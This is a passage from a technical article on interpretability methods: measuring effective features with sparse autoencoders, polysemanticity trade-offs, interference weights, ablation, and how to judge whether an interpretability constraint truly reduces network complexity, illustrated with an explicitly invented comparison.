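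### Counting effective features

An SAE can also provide a count that isn't limited by the number of units. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, add up the activation of each dictionary entry over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. With p_i for the share of entry i, the number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i).

This is the formula for the effective rank, with shares of SAE activation in place of shares of variance. Three entries with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give about 2.8 effective features. Dividing F by the number of units N gives ψ, their measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer represents more effective features than it has units. The effective rank can't exceed N, so dividing it by N can't give a value above 1.

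They validated the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five units. Because the weights of these models are known, they could calculate a reference value for each. They then trained an SAE with 40 entries on 10,000 activations from each model, and the resulting counts correlated with the reference values at 0.94. This shows that the measure ranks toy models well, but not that the counts are right, since doubling every count would leave the correlation unchanged.

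A test on algorithmic tasks gives some support to the absolute values. Bereska and colleagues trained small transformers to reverse or sort sequences while giving them fewer and fewer dimensions. They found about 12 effective features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When the number of dimensions fell below the count, performance got worse and ψ stayed at or below 1. These tasks use most of their features on every input, so superposition would cause constant interference, and one would expect the count to be close to the number of dimensions needed.

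The count depends on how the SAE was trained. In a network with 64 hidden units, Bereska and colleagues varied the dictionary size from half to 16 times that number. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising because the SAE split single features into ever finer pieces. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

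The number of effective features can be uncertain even for a single published SAE. For the second feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, the paper's main text gives 5,600 effective features out of 21,000 active entries, while a figure caption gives 10,000. The paper also states that the layer has 20 times as many effective features as neurons, which fits the larger number better.

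For these reasons, Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings instead of reading F as a literal number of features. But identical settings can still affect a constrained and an ordinary network differently. The SAE's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty times the total activation. If one network's activations are ten times as large, its squared error is a hundred times as large but its total activation is only ten times as large. A penalty of 0.1 then acts like a penalty of 0.01, the setting that produced runaway counts. Scaling both networks' activations to the same average length before training the SAEs avoids this error.

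Zhang and Wang's results suggest that F can also miscount features. If a few dominant entries take up more of the activation, F falls because the shares are less even, but each of those entries may mix several features. If an SAE contains duplicates of one entry, F rises without any new feature. A lower F for a constrained network would be more convincing if its dominant entries were at least as readable as the ordinary network's.

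The effect of a training constraint on F may also depend on the size of the network. Bereska and colleagues studied adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause mistakes. It raised F by up to a factor of two in image classifiers with two classes and cut it by up to 60 percent in those with ten. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. Adversarial training isn't an interpretability constraint, but these results are a reason not to generalise from one width or one task.

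### The price of single meanings

If an SAE's entries are still polysemantic, one could try to penalise mixed meanings directly. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, show that this can't improve the best attainable combination of sparsity and accuracy, and often worsens it. They compare SAEs on three quantities:

- The rate is the average number of active entries, so a low rate means a short description.
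- The distortion is the mean squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity is the average of 1 − max cos² over the dictionary, where the cosine compares an entry's direction with each true concept. It is 0 if every entry points along one concept, and 0.5 for an entry that mixes two perpendicular concepts equally.

The general result follows from the definitions. At a given distortion, a stricter limit on polysemanticity permits a smaller set of SAEs, so the lowest rate among them can't be lower than under a looser limit. It can be equal, though, so requiring one meaning per unit sometimes doesn't raise the rate.

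The size of the cost depends on how often concepts occur together. Suppose two perpendicular concepts, each of strength 1, appear together on 30 percent of inputs and separately on 5 percent each. These are three possible dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two entries, one for each concept | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| One entry, for the first concept only | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
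| One entry that writes both concepts whenever either appears | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

The mixed entry makes an error of 1 when only one concept is present, which happens on 10 percent of inputs. If the SAE has room for only one entry, the mixed one is far more accurate. Separate entries eliminate the error but raise the rate from 0.40 to 0.70.

In both single-meaning rows, rate and distortion add up to 0.70, the average number of concepts present. Mencattini and colleagues prove that this holds for every monosemantic SAE in their simplified model, because each concept that appears either uses an active entry or adds 1 to the squared error. The rule does not apply to a mixed entry, because it covers two concepts with one active entry.

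How often concepts occur together matters here, and this can differ from their correlation. Two independent concepts that each appear on 80 percent of inputs have zero correlation, but they occur together on 64 percent of inputs. A single entry that mixes them then has a distortion of 0.32, compared with 0.80 for an entry that represents only one.

The exact increases in rate or distortion depend on the strong assumptions that concepts are either present or absent, that their directions are perpendicular, and that dictionary entries are simple sums of concepts. Real features overlap and vary in strength. In a simulation with 20 non-perpendicular concepts in six dimensions, stricter limits on polysemanticity again gave worse combinations of rate and distortion. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training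 data. This follows within their model but is less certain outside it, where existing SAEs may not have reached the best attainable trade-off.

They also used the theory to test nine published measures of SAE quality on SAEs for Gemma. They argue that a valid measure of polysemanticity should tend to improve as rate and distortion are allowed to rise, and none of the nine clearly passed this test. A popular automated measure, in which a language model explains each entry and another predicts its activations from the explanation, went in the wrong direction for 89 percent of the relevant pairs of SAEs.

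This is weaker evidence against the measure than it appears, because the theorem concerns the best possible SAE at each rate and distortion, while the test compares particular trained SAEs. A badly trained SAE can have high rate, distortion and polysemanticity at once, so even a perfect measure could fail on some pairs.

Because of this trade-off, a comparison of networks needs to report each description's readability together with its rate and residual. An SAE for a constrained network may have cleaner entries only because it uses more of them per input or reconstructs less of the activations. A difference in entry quality is more informative when both descriptions have the same rate and distortion.

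### Readable features with tangled connections

Even if every entry in a dictionary were perfectly readable, the connections between entries would still need explaining. Olah and colleagues' toy model suggests that many of these connections are accidental. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* tests this idea on a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The researchers replaced the transformer's feed-forward layer with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input through sparse features, and kept an error term for what the transcoder missed.

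They then calculated the direct effect of every token, position and feature on every feature or output it can influence, along with the weights that determine attention. These are virtual weights, because the network doesn't store them separately. Each is a product of stored weights that passes through the residual stream, which has only 256 dimensions. There are about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

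With so few dimensions, accidental connections are unavoidable. The 4,096 features and 4,096 output tokens form about 16.8 million pairs. If their directions were random, a typical pair would have an overlap of about 0.06 in magnitude, but the largest overlap would be about a third of that of perfectly aligned directions, so some unrelated pairs would look strongly connected.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model must predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight only makes predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because other paths outweigh this weight, and "E" is the only continuation that all of those paths make more likely.

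The researchers define interference weights as connections that are either irrelevant or harmful. To find these connections, they measured how much each weight changes the model's output (its effectiveness) and whether removing it raises or lowers the loss (its helpfulness). A weight's size was a poor guide to either measure. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, although for some features, such as one that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were the useful ones.

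Effectiveness was a better guide, since removing the least effective 70 percent of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. The most effective weights were mostly helpful, but some were harmful. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, sorting by effectiveness moved irrelevant connections to Arabic script down the list but did not fully separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

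Pruning 85 percent of the virtual weights still leaves about 50 million to interpret, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would allow sparser connections. It isn't known how these proportions change in larger models, which have many layers and normalisation steps that this one lacks.

A single weight can be misleading even when it is effective. One feature responds mainly to line breaks, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant value. Someone who read only the direct weights would wrongly conclude that the feature tracks position.

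Measures of dimension don't capture this kind of complexity. The 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights from features to outputs has a rank of at most 256, because every connection passes through the residual stream. The table looks simple when measured by rank, but a reader still has 16.8 million entries to examine. Pruning the table can make it easier to read while raising its rank, because even a very sparse matrix, such as the identity matrix, can have full rank.

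## How to tell a reduction in complexity from a move

A real reduction in complexity should lower effective dimensionality in the constrained layer without raising it elsewhere or hurting task performance. To distinguish this from a move, a comparison has to measure dimensionality wherever it could have risen and rule out other causes of the drop in the constrained layer.

### The comparison, step by step

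1. Match the task loss, because a network that does less of the task may need fewer dimensions. Researchers can stop the better network's training early or enlarge the worse one. Early stopping leaves a network less trained and enlarging it changes its width, so it is safer to try both.
2. Run both networks on the same inputs, with enough of them that the sample size doesn't limit the counts.
3. Vary width separately by training both kinds of network at several widths. Otherwise a difference in width could pass for an effect of the constraint.
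4. Measure every layer, including those the constraint doesn't touch, and measure the residual of whatever description people use to read the network.
5. Report the PR, the effective rank and an estimate of intrinsic dimension at several neighbour orders. If they disagree, the networks may differ mainly in their weak directions or in fine variation.
6. Add an untrained control, with the same architecture and random weights, to find out how much of the difference exists before any learning. Add a rotated control too, by rotating a layer's activations at random and building the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights. The function and the PR stay the same, so any score that changes depends on how features line up with units.
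7. Repeat the training with different seeds, which set the random starting weights. With three seeds per group, the two groups would separate completely by chance one time in ten. With five, the chance is one in 126.

*Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Norton, 2026) illustrates how much some of these steps matter. Norton used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, to train agents to play Atari games. In the "frozen" agents, the convolutional layers kept their random starting weights and only the later layers learned, while in the control agents every layer learned. Freezing isn't an interpretability constraint, but the measurement problems are the same.

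The choice of inputs changed the PR of a single network. One Breakout control agent had a PR of 8.9 when the game always carried out its chosen move, and 3.6 when the game sometimes repeated the previous move instead. The frozen agents' average PR was almost the same as the control's in the first condition and nearly three times as high in the second. An agent's moves also determine what it sees next, so two agents can receive different pictures even under the same rules. Showing both agents the same recorded pictures would remove that difference.

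PR also changed with sample size. When Norton increased the number of test games from 30 to 100, one frozen Breakout agent's PR rose from 3.0 to 7.7, while the control agent's fell from 9.6 to 3.6.

Norton counted the active units, those with an average output above 0.01, in frozen agents that had learned Pong with different layer widths and random seeds. The agent with a 32-unit layer had 5 active units, those with 64 units had 3, 6 and 8, and those with 128 units had 5 and 14. Someone who trained only one agent per width could have found 5, 8 and 14, an apparent effect of width, or 5, 3 and 5, with no apparent effect.

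### Why variance is not use

The variance along a direction measures how much the activations change, but the direction's effect on the next layer also depends on its outgoing weight. A direction with variance 0.01 and an outgoing weight of 10 contributes as much variance to the next layer as a direction with variance 1 and a weight of 1. A direction with variance 100 and a weight of zero contributes nothing, though it would dominate the PR.

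Three of Norton's control agents for Pong had the same number of active units but very different PRs. All 64 units of the first trained layer were active in each agent, while the PR of the following layer's output was about 11, 13 and 29 (31 in another evaluation of the third agent). But the agents also differed in skill. On a scale from −21 to +21, the two with low PRs scored above 20, and the third scored about 14. Neither measure shows which directions the agents used to choose their moves.

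Ablation directly tests whether a network uses a particular part. Researchers disable that part and measure how much worse the network performs. Norton set all the active units in the first trained layer to zero, and every Pong agent's score fell to −21. In the control agents, this disabled the whole layer, so the result couldn't show which of the 64 units mattered.

In the game Freeway, two frozen agents with four and five active units scored 22.0 and 20.8. Removing those units left the first agent's score at 21.9 but reduced the second's to zero. The first agent evidently didn't use its four units. A player can do fairly well in Freeway by always moving up, without looking at the screen.

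Norton classifies the second agent's units as functional, but the agent still scored 22.4 when he switched off the active units in the next layer. It could therefore play well without the information from its five units, and setting them to zero probably hurt its play by sending the next layer values it never normally received. Ablation can show that a network doesn't use a unit, but it can also overstate how much the network uses one. Replacing a unit's activation with its average, or with its value on another input, reduces this problem.

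Ablation can also find a unit that other tests miss. One Pong agent relied on three active units, and removing one of them cut its score from 19.4 to 7.4, although that unit's activation was nearly the same whether the agent moved up, moved down or did neither. Norton explains that the unit tracks the expected future score. But the network uses that prediction only during training, so if removing the unit lowers the score, the unit must also affect the moves, perhaps in combination with the other two.

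To check a dimension count, researchers can ablate principal components instead of units. They start with the lowest-variance component, hold the activations at their average along it, and continue upward until the loss rises by a chosen amount. The number of components left is an upper bound on how many the network needs, since removing them in another order might leave fewer. As a control, researchers can remove random directions with the same total variance. Removing units in groups as well as singly guards against redundancy, because one of two units with the same signal can often replace the other.

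### Task-relevant dimension

Another approach is to estimate how many dimensions a representation needs to predict something else. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem et al., 2026) does this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The method needs many pairs (X, Y), such as two successive video frames (X) and the next two (Y).

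One network compresses X to k numbers, and another compresses Y to k numbers. A third network, the critic, learns to distinguish true pairs from mismatched ones using only the compressed versions. The better the critic does, the higher the estimated mutual information. The task-relevant dimension is the smallest k at which the estimate stops rising.

The number of dimensions measured depends on the form of the critic. A common critic multiplies the two compressed vectors number by number and adds up the results. It needed five dimensions on data with four shared dimensions, and many more than one on clustered data with one shared dimension. Gulati and colleagues instead feed both vectors into a small network, which can learn complicated relationships without extra dimensions. This critic gave the correct number of dimensions for both datasets, four and one.

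Training a new model for every k would be slow, so they also propose a shorter procedure:

1. Choose k well above the expected dimension. They often used 64.
2. Train the model, and keep the version from the point in training where the estimated information on held-out data was highest.
3. Calculate the covariances between the compressed X and the compressed Y.
4. Apply the PR formula to the singular values of that matrix.

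If the two compressed vectors were identical, the matrix would be an ordinary covariance matrix and the result would be its PR. When they differ, only variation that X and Y share contributes on average, so independent noise in either one largely cancels.

Gulati and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, made by passing a few hidden variables through a fixed nonlinear network to produce 500 observed numbers. About 1,000 samples were enough to recover the number of hidden variables in their two main examples. Adding noise lowered the estimated information but not the estimated dimension, whereas estimates from TwoNN and the maximum-likelihood estimator tended toward the ambient dimension. On videos, the method gave about 2 for a single pendulum and 4 for a double one, which match the number of variables needed to describe each system's motion.

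They tested synthetic data, simulated magnets and videos, so we don't yet know how accurate the method is on the layers of trained networks. They also caution that the result depends on the architecture, the number of samples and the choice of pairs. For a network layer, X could be the activations, but Y is harder to choose. If Y is one of ten class labels, a single number can separate the classes, so the task-relevant dimension could be 1 however complicated the layer is. If Y is the network's own continuous output, X determines it exactly and the mutual information is usually infinite, but the estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of pairs in a training batch, which is 7 bits for 128 pairs. The pendulum results suggest that the estimated dimension may still be correct, since a pendulum's past almost determines its future. Tasks with several continuous targets, such as object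 positions, seem the best place to start.

### Complexity in the weights

None of these methods measures how precisely training has to set the weights. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, proposed a count that does. They gave a network random starting weights and let training change them only along d random directions:

weights = starting weights + P × (d trainable numbers).

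P is a fixed random matrix with d columns, one per direction. The intrinsic dimension of the objective landscape is the smallest d at which the network reaches 90 percent of the performance of ordinary training. It differs from the intrinsic dimension of a representation because it counts directions among possible weights.

"Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes" gives a toy example with 1,000 weights in ten groups of 100. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. From any solution, the weights can move in 990 independent directions without changing these sums. Only the other ten directions matter, and training in a random subspace succeeded once the subspace had ten dimensions.

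To classify handwritten digits, a fully connected network with 199,210 parameters needed about 750 trainable numbers, and a convolutional network with 44,426 parameters needed about 290. When Li and colleagues applied the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image, the fully connected network still needed 750, but the convolutional network needed 1,400. The convolutional architecture assumes that neighbouring pixels are related, and the weights had to compensate when they weren't. An interpretability constraint that suits a task badly might similarly increase how many trainable numbers a network needs, even if the activations looked simpler.

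Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) formalized the idea in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They define the intrinsic dimension as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional plane is certain to meet the set of all weight settings that solve the problem. In the toy example, the solutions form a flat 990-dimensional set, and a random plane of ten dimensions always meets it.

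If a constraint only forbids some of the weight settings that would otherwise work, the intrinsic dimension must stay the same or rise, so a rise doesn't prove that complexity moved into the weights. In an extreme case, Araya and colleagues considered only the solutions with the smallest sum of absolute or squared weights. The intrinsic dimension then equals the total number of parameters, however simple the task, because these solutions occupy a bounded region that a smaller plane can miss. Accepting approximate solutions, as Li and colleagues did, reduces this effect.

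Width also affects the count. Suppose a network with one hidden layer of M units learns a function of D inputs that another such network computes with R units. The intrinsic dimension lies between R(D − 2) + M and R(D + 1) + M. With R = 10 and D = 100, it is between 1,080 and 1,110 when M = 100, and between 1,980 and 2,010 when M = 1,000. Li and colleagues found much less change in practice, where the measured count varied by a factor of 1.33 across 20 fully connected networks whose number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.

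Sparse networks need a different version of the test. If only 1,000 of a million weights may be nonzero, the allowed settings form flat pieces of 1,000 dimensions each. A random plane needs at least 999,000 dimensions to meet any of them, whatever the task. Researchers could instead choose the nonzero positions first and use random directions only among those weights. A fair comparison then has to include the information needed to specify the positions. For 1,000 positions out of a million, that is about 11,400 bits, as much as 356 numbers of 32 bits each.

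### An invented comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Two networks each have three hidden layers of 1,000 units. One is ordinary, and the other has a penalty on layer 2 that favours one meaning per unit. An SAE describes layer 2 in both.

| Measurement | Ordinary network | Constrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PR of layer 1 | 80 | 120 |
| PR of layer 2 | 80 | 22 |
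| Effective rank of layer 2 | 80 | 26 |
| PR of layer 3 | 80 | 120 |
| Share of layer 2's variance in the residual | 5% | 5% |
| PR of the residual | 4 | 100 |
| Layer 2 components needed to keep the loss below 0.51 | 77 | 112 |

Someone who measured only layer 2 would conclude that the constraint had removed almost three quarters of the dimensions. The effective rank is consistent with that conclusion, the two networks have matching losses, and the SAE explains 95 percent of the variance in both.

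The other rows reverse that conclusion. In the ordinary network, layer 2 has 80 directions with variance 1, and the SAE misses four of them. In the constrained network, layer 2 has 20 directions with variance 1, each on its own readable unit, and 100 more with variance 0.01. These weak directions account for only 1/21 of the variance, so they barely affect the PR, and the SAE misses them all. Layer 3 then amplifies them tenfold, which gives them variance 1 again and raises the PR to 120.

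Ablation shows that the network uses these weak directions. Removing all 100 raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.90. Removing one strong direction, which has the same variance as all the weak ones combined, raises it only to 0.52.

The remaining steps rule out other explanations:

- Both networks receive the same 10,000 inputs, so the limited sample lowers even the largest PR by only about 1 percent.
- The pattern is the same with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 units per layer, so width doesn't explain it.
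- Layer 2 has a PR of 60 before training in both networks, so the fall to 22 comes from training.
- Rotating layer 2 leaves the loss and every count in the table unchanged (with the SAE rotated too), but the 20 readable units disappear.
- At the dimensions in the table, estimates from neighbour distances are too low on artificial data, so they can't settle the question.
- Over five seeds, the ordinary network needs 74 to 81 components in layer 2 and the constrained network needs 105 to 118.

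The task-relevant dimension is 10 in both networks because the task is to predict ten continuous quantities. Ten numbers would be enough in principle, but the later layers compute the predictions from many more directions. The random-subspace count rises from 900 to 1,400 with the constraint. Complexity moving into the weights could explain this rise, but so could the constraint ruling out some solutions.

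The constraint gave layer 2 a smaller and more readable set of strong features. It also left 100 directions that the network needs but the SAE doesn't describe, so most of the computation became harder to inspect.

### Why layers don't add up

Adding the counts for all the layers does not settle such a comparison, because the total counts a feature once for every layer that represents it. In the example, the totals are 240 for the ordinary network and 262 for the constrained one, but the ordinary network represents the same 80 features in all three layers, so its total counts each of them three times. Adding a fourth layer that only copies the third would raise its total to 320, above the constrained network's 262, without adding any feature.

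Joining the layers' activations into one vector per input avoids counting exact copies more than once. If every feature keeps its own direction in each layer, the joined vectors have a PR of 80 in the ordinary network. In the constrained network, the 20 strong features each have a total variance of 3 and the other 100 each have 2.01 (1 + 0.01 + 1), which gives a PR of about 117.

But the joint count depends on how researchers scale the layers. If they first scale every layer to the same total variance, layer 2's strong features get more weight, and the constrained network's joint PR falls to 80, the same as the ordinary network's. Curved features cause a different error. Two layers can bend the same variable in different ways, which gives the joined vectors more linear dimensions than either layer has alone. Researchers can avoid both problems by counting each layer's dimensions separately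 and using ablation to show which directions the network uses.
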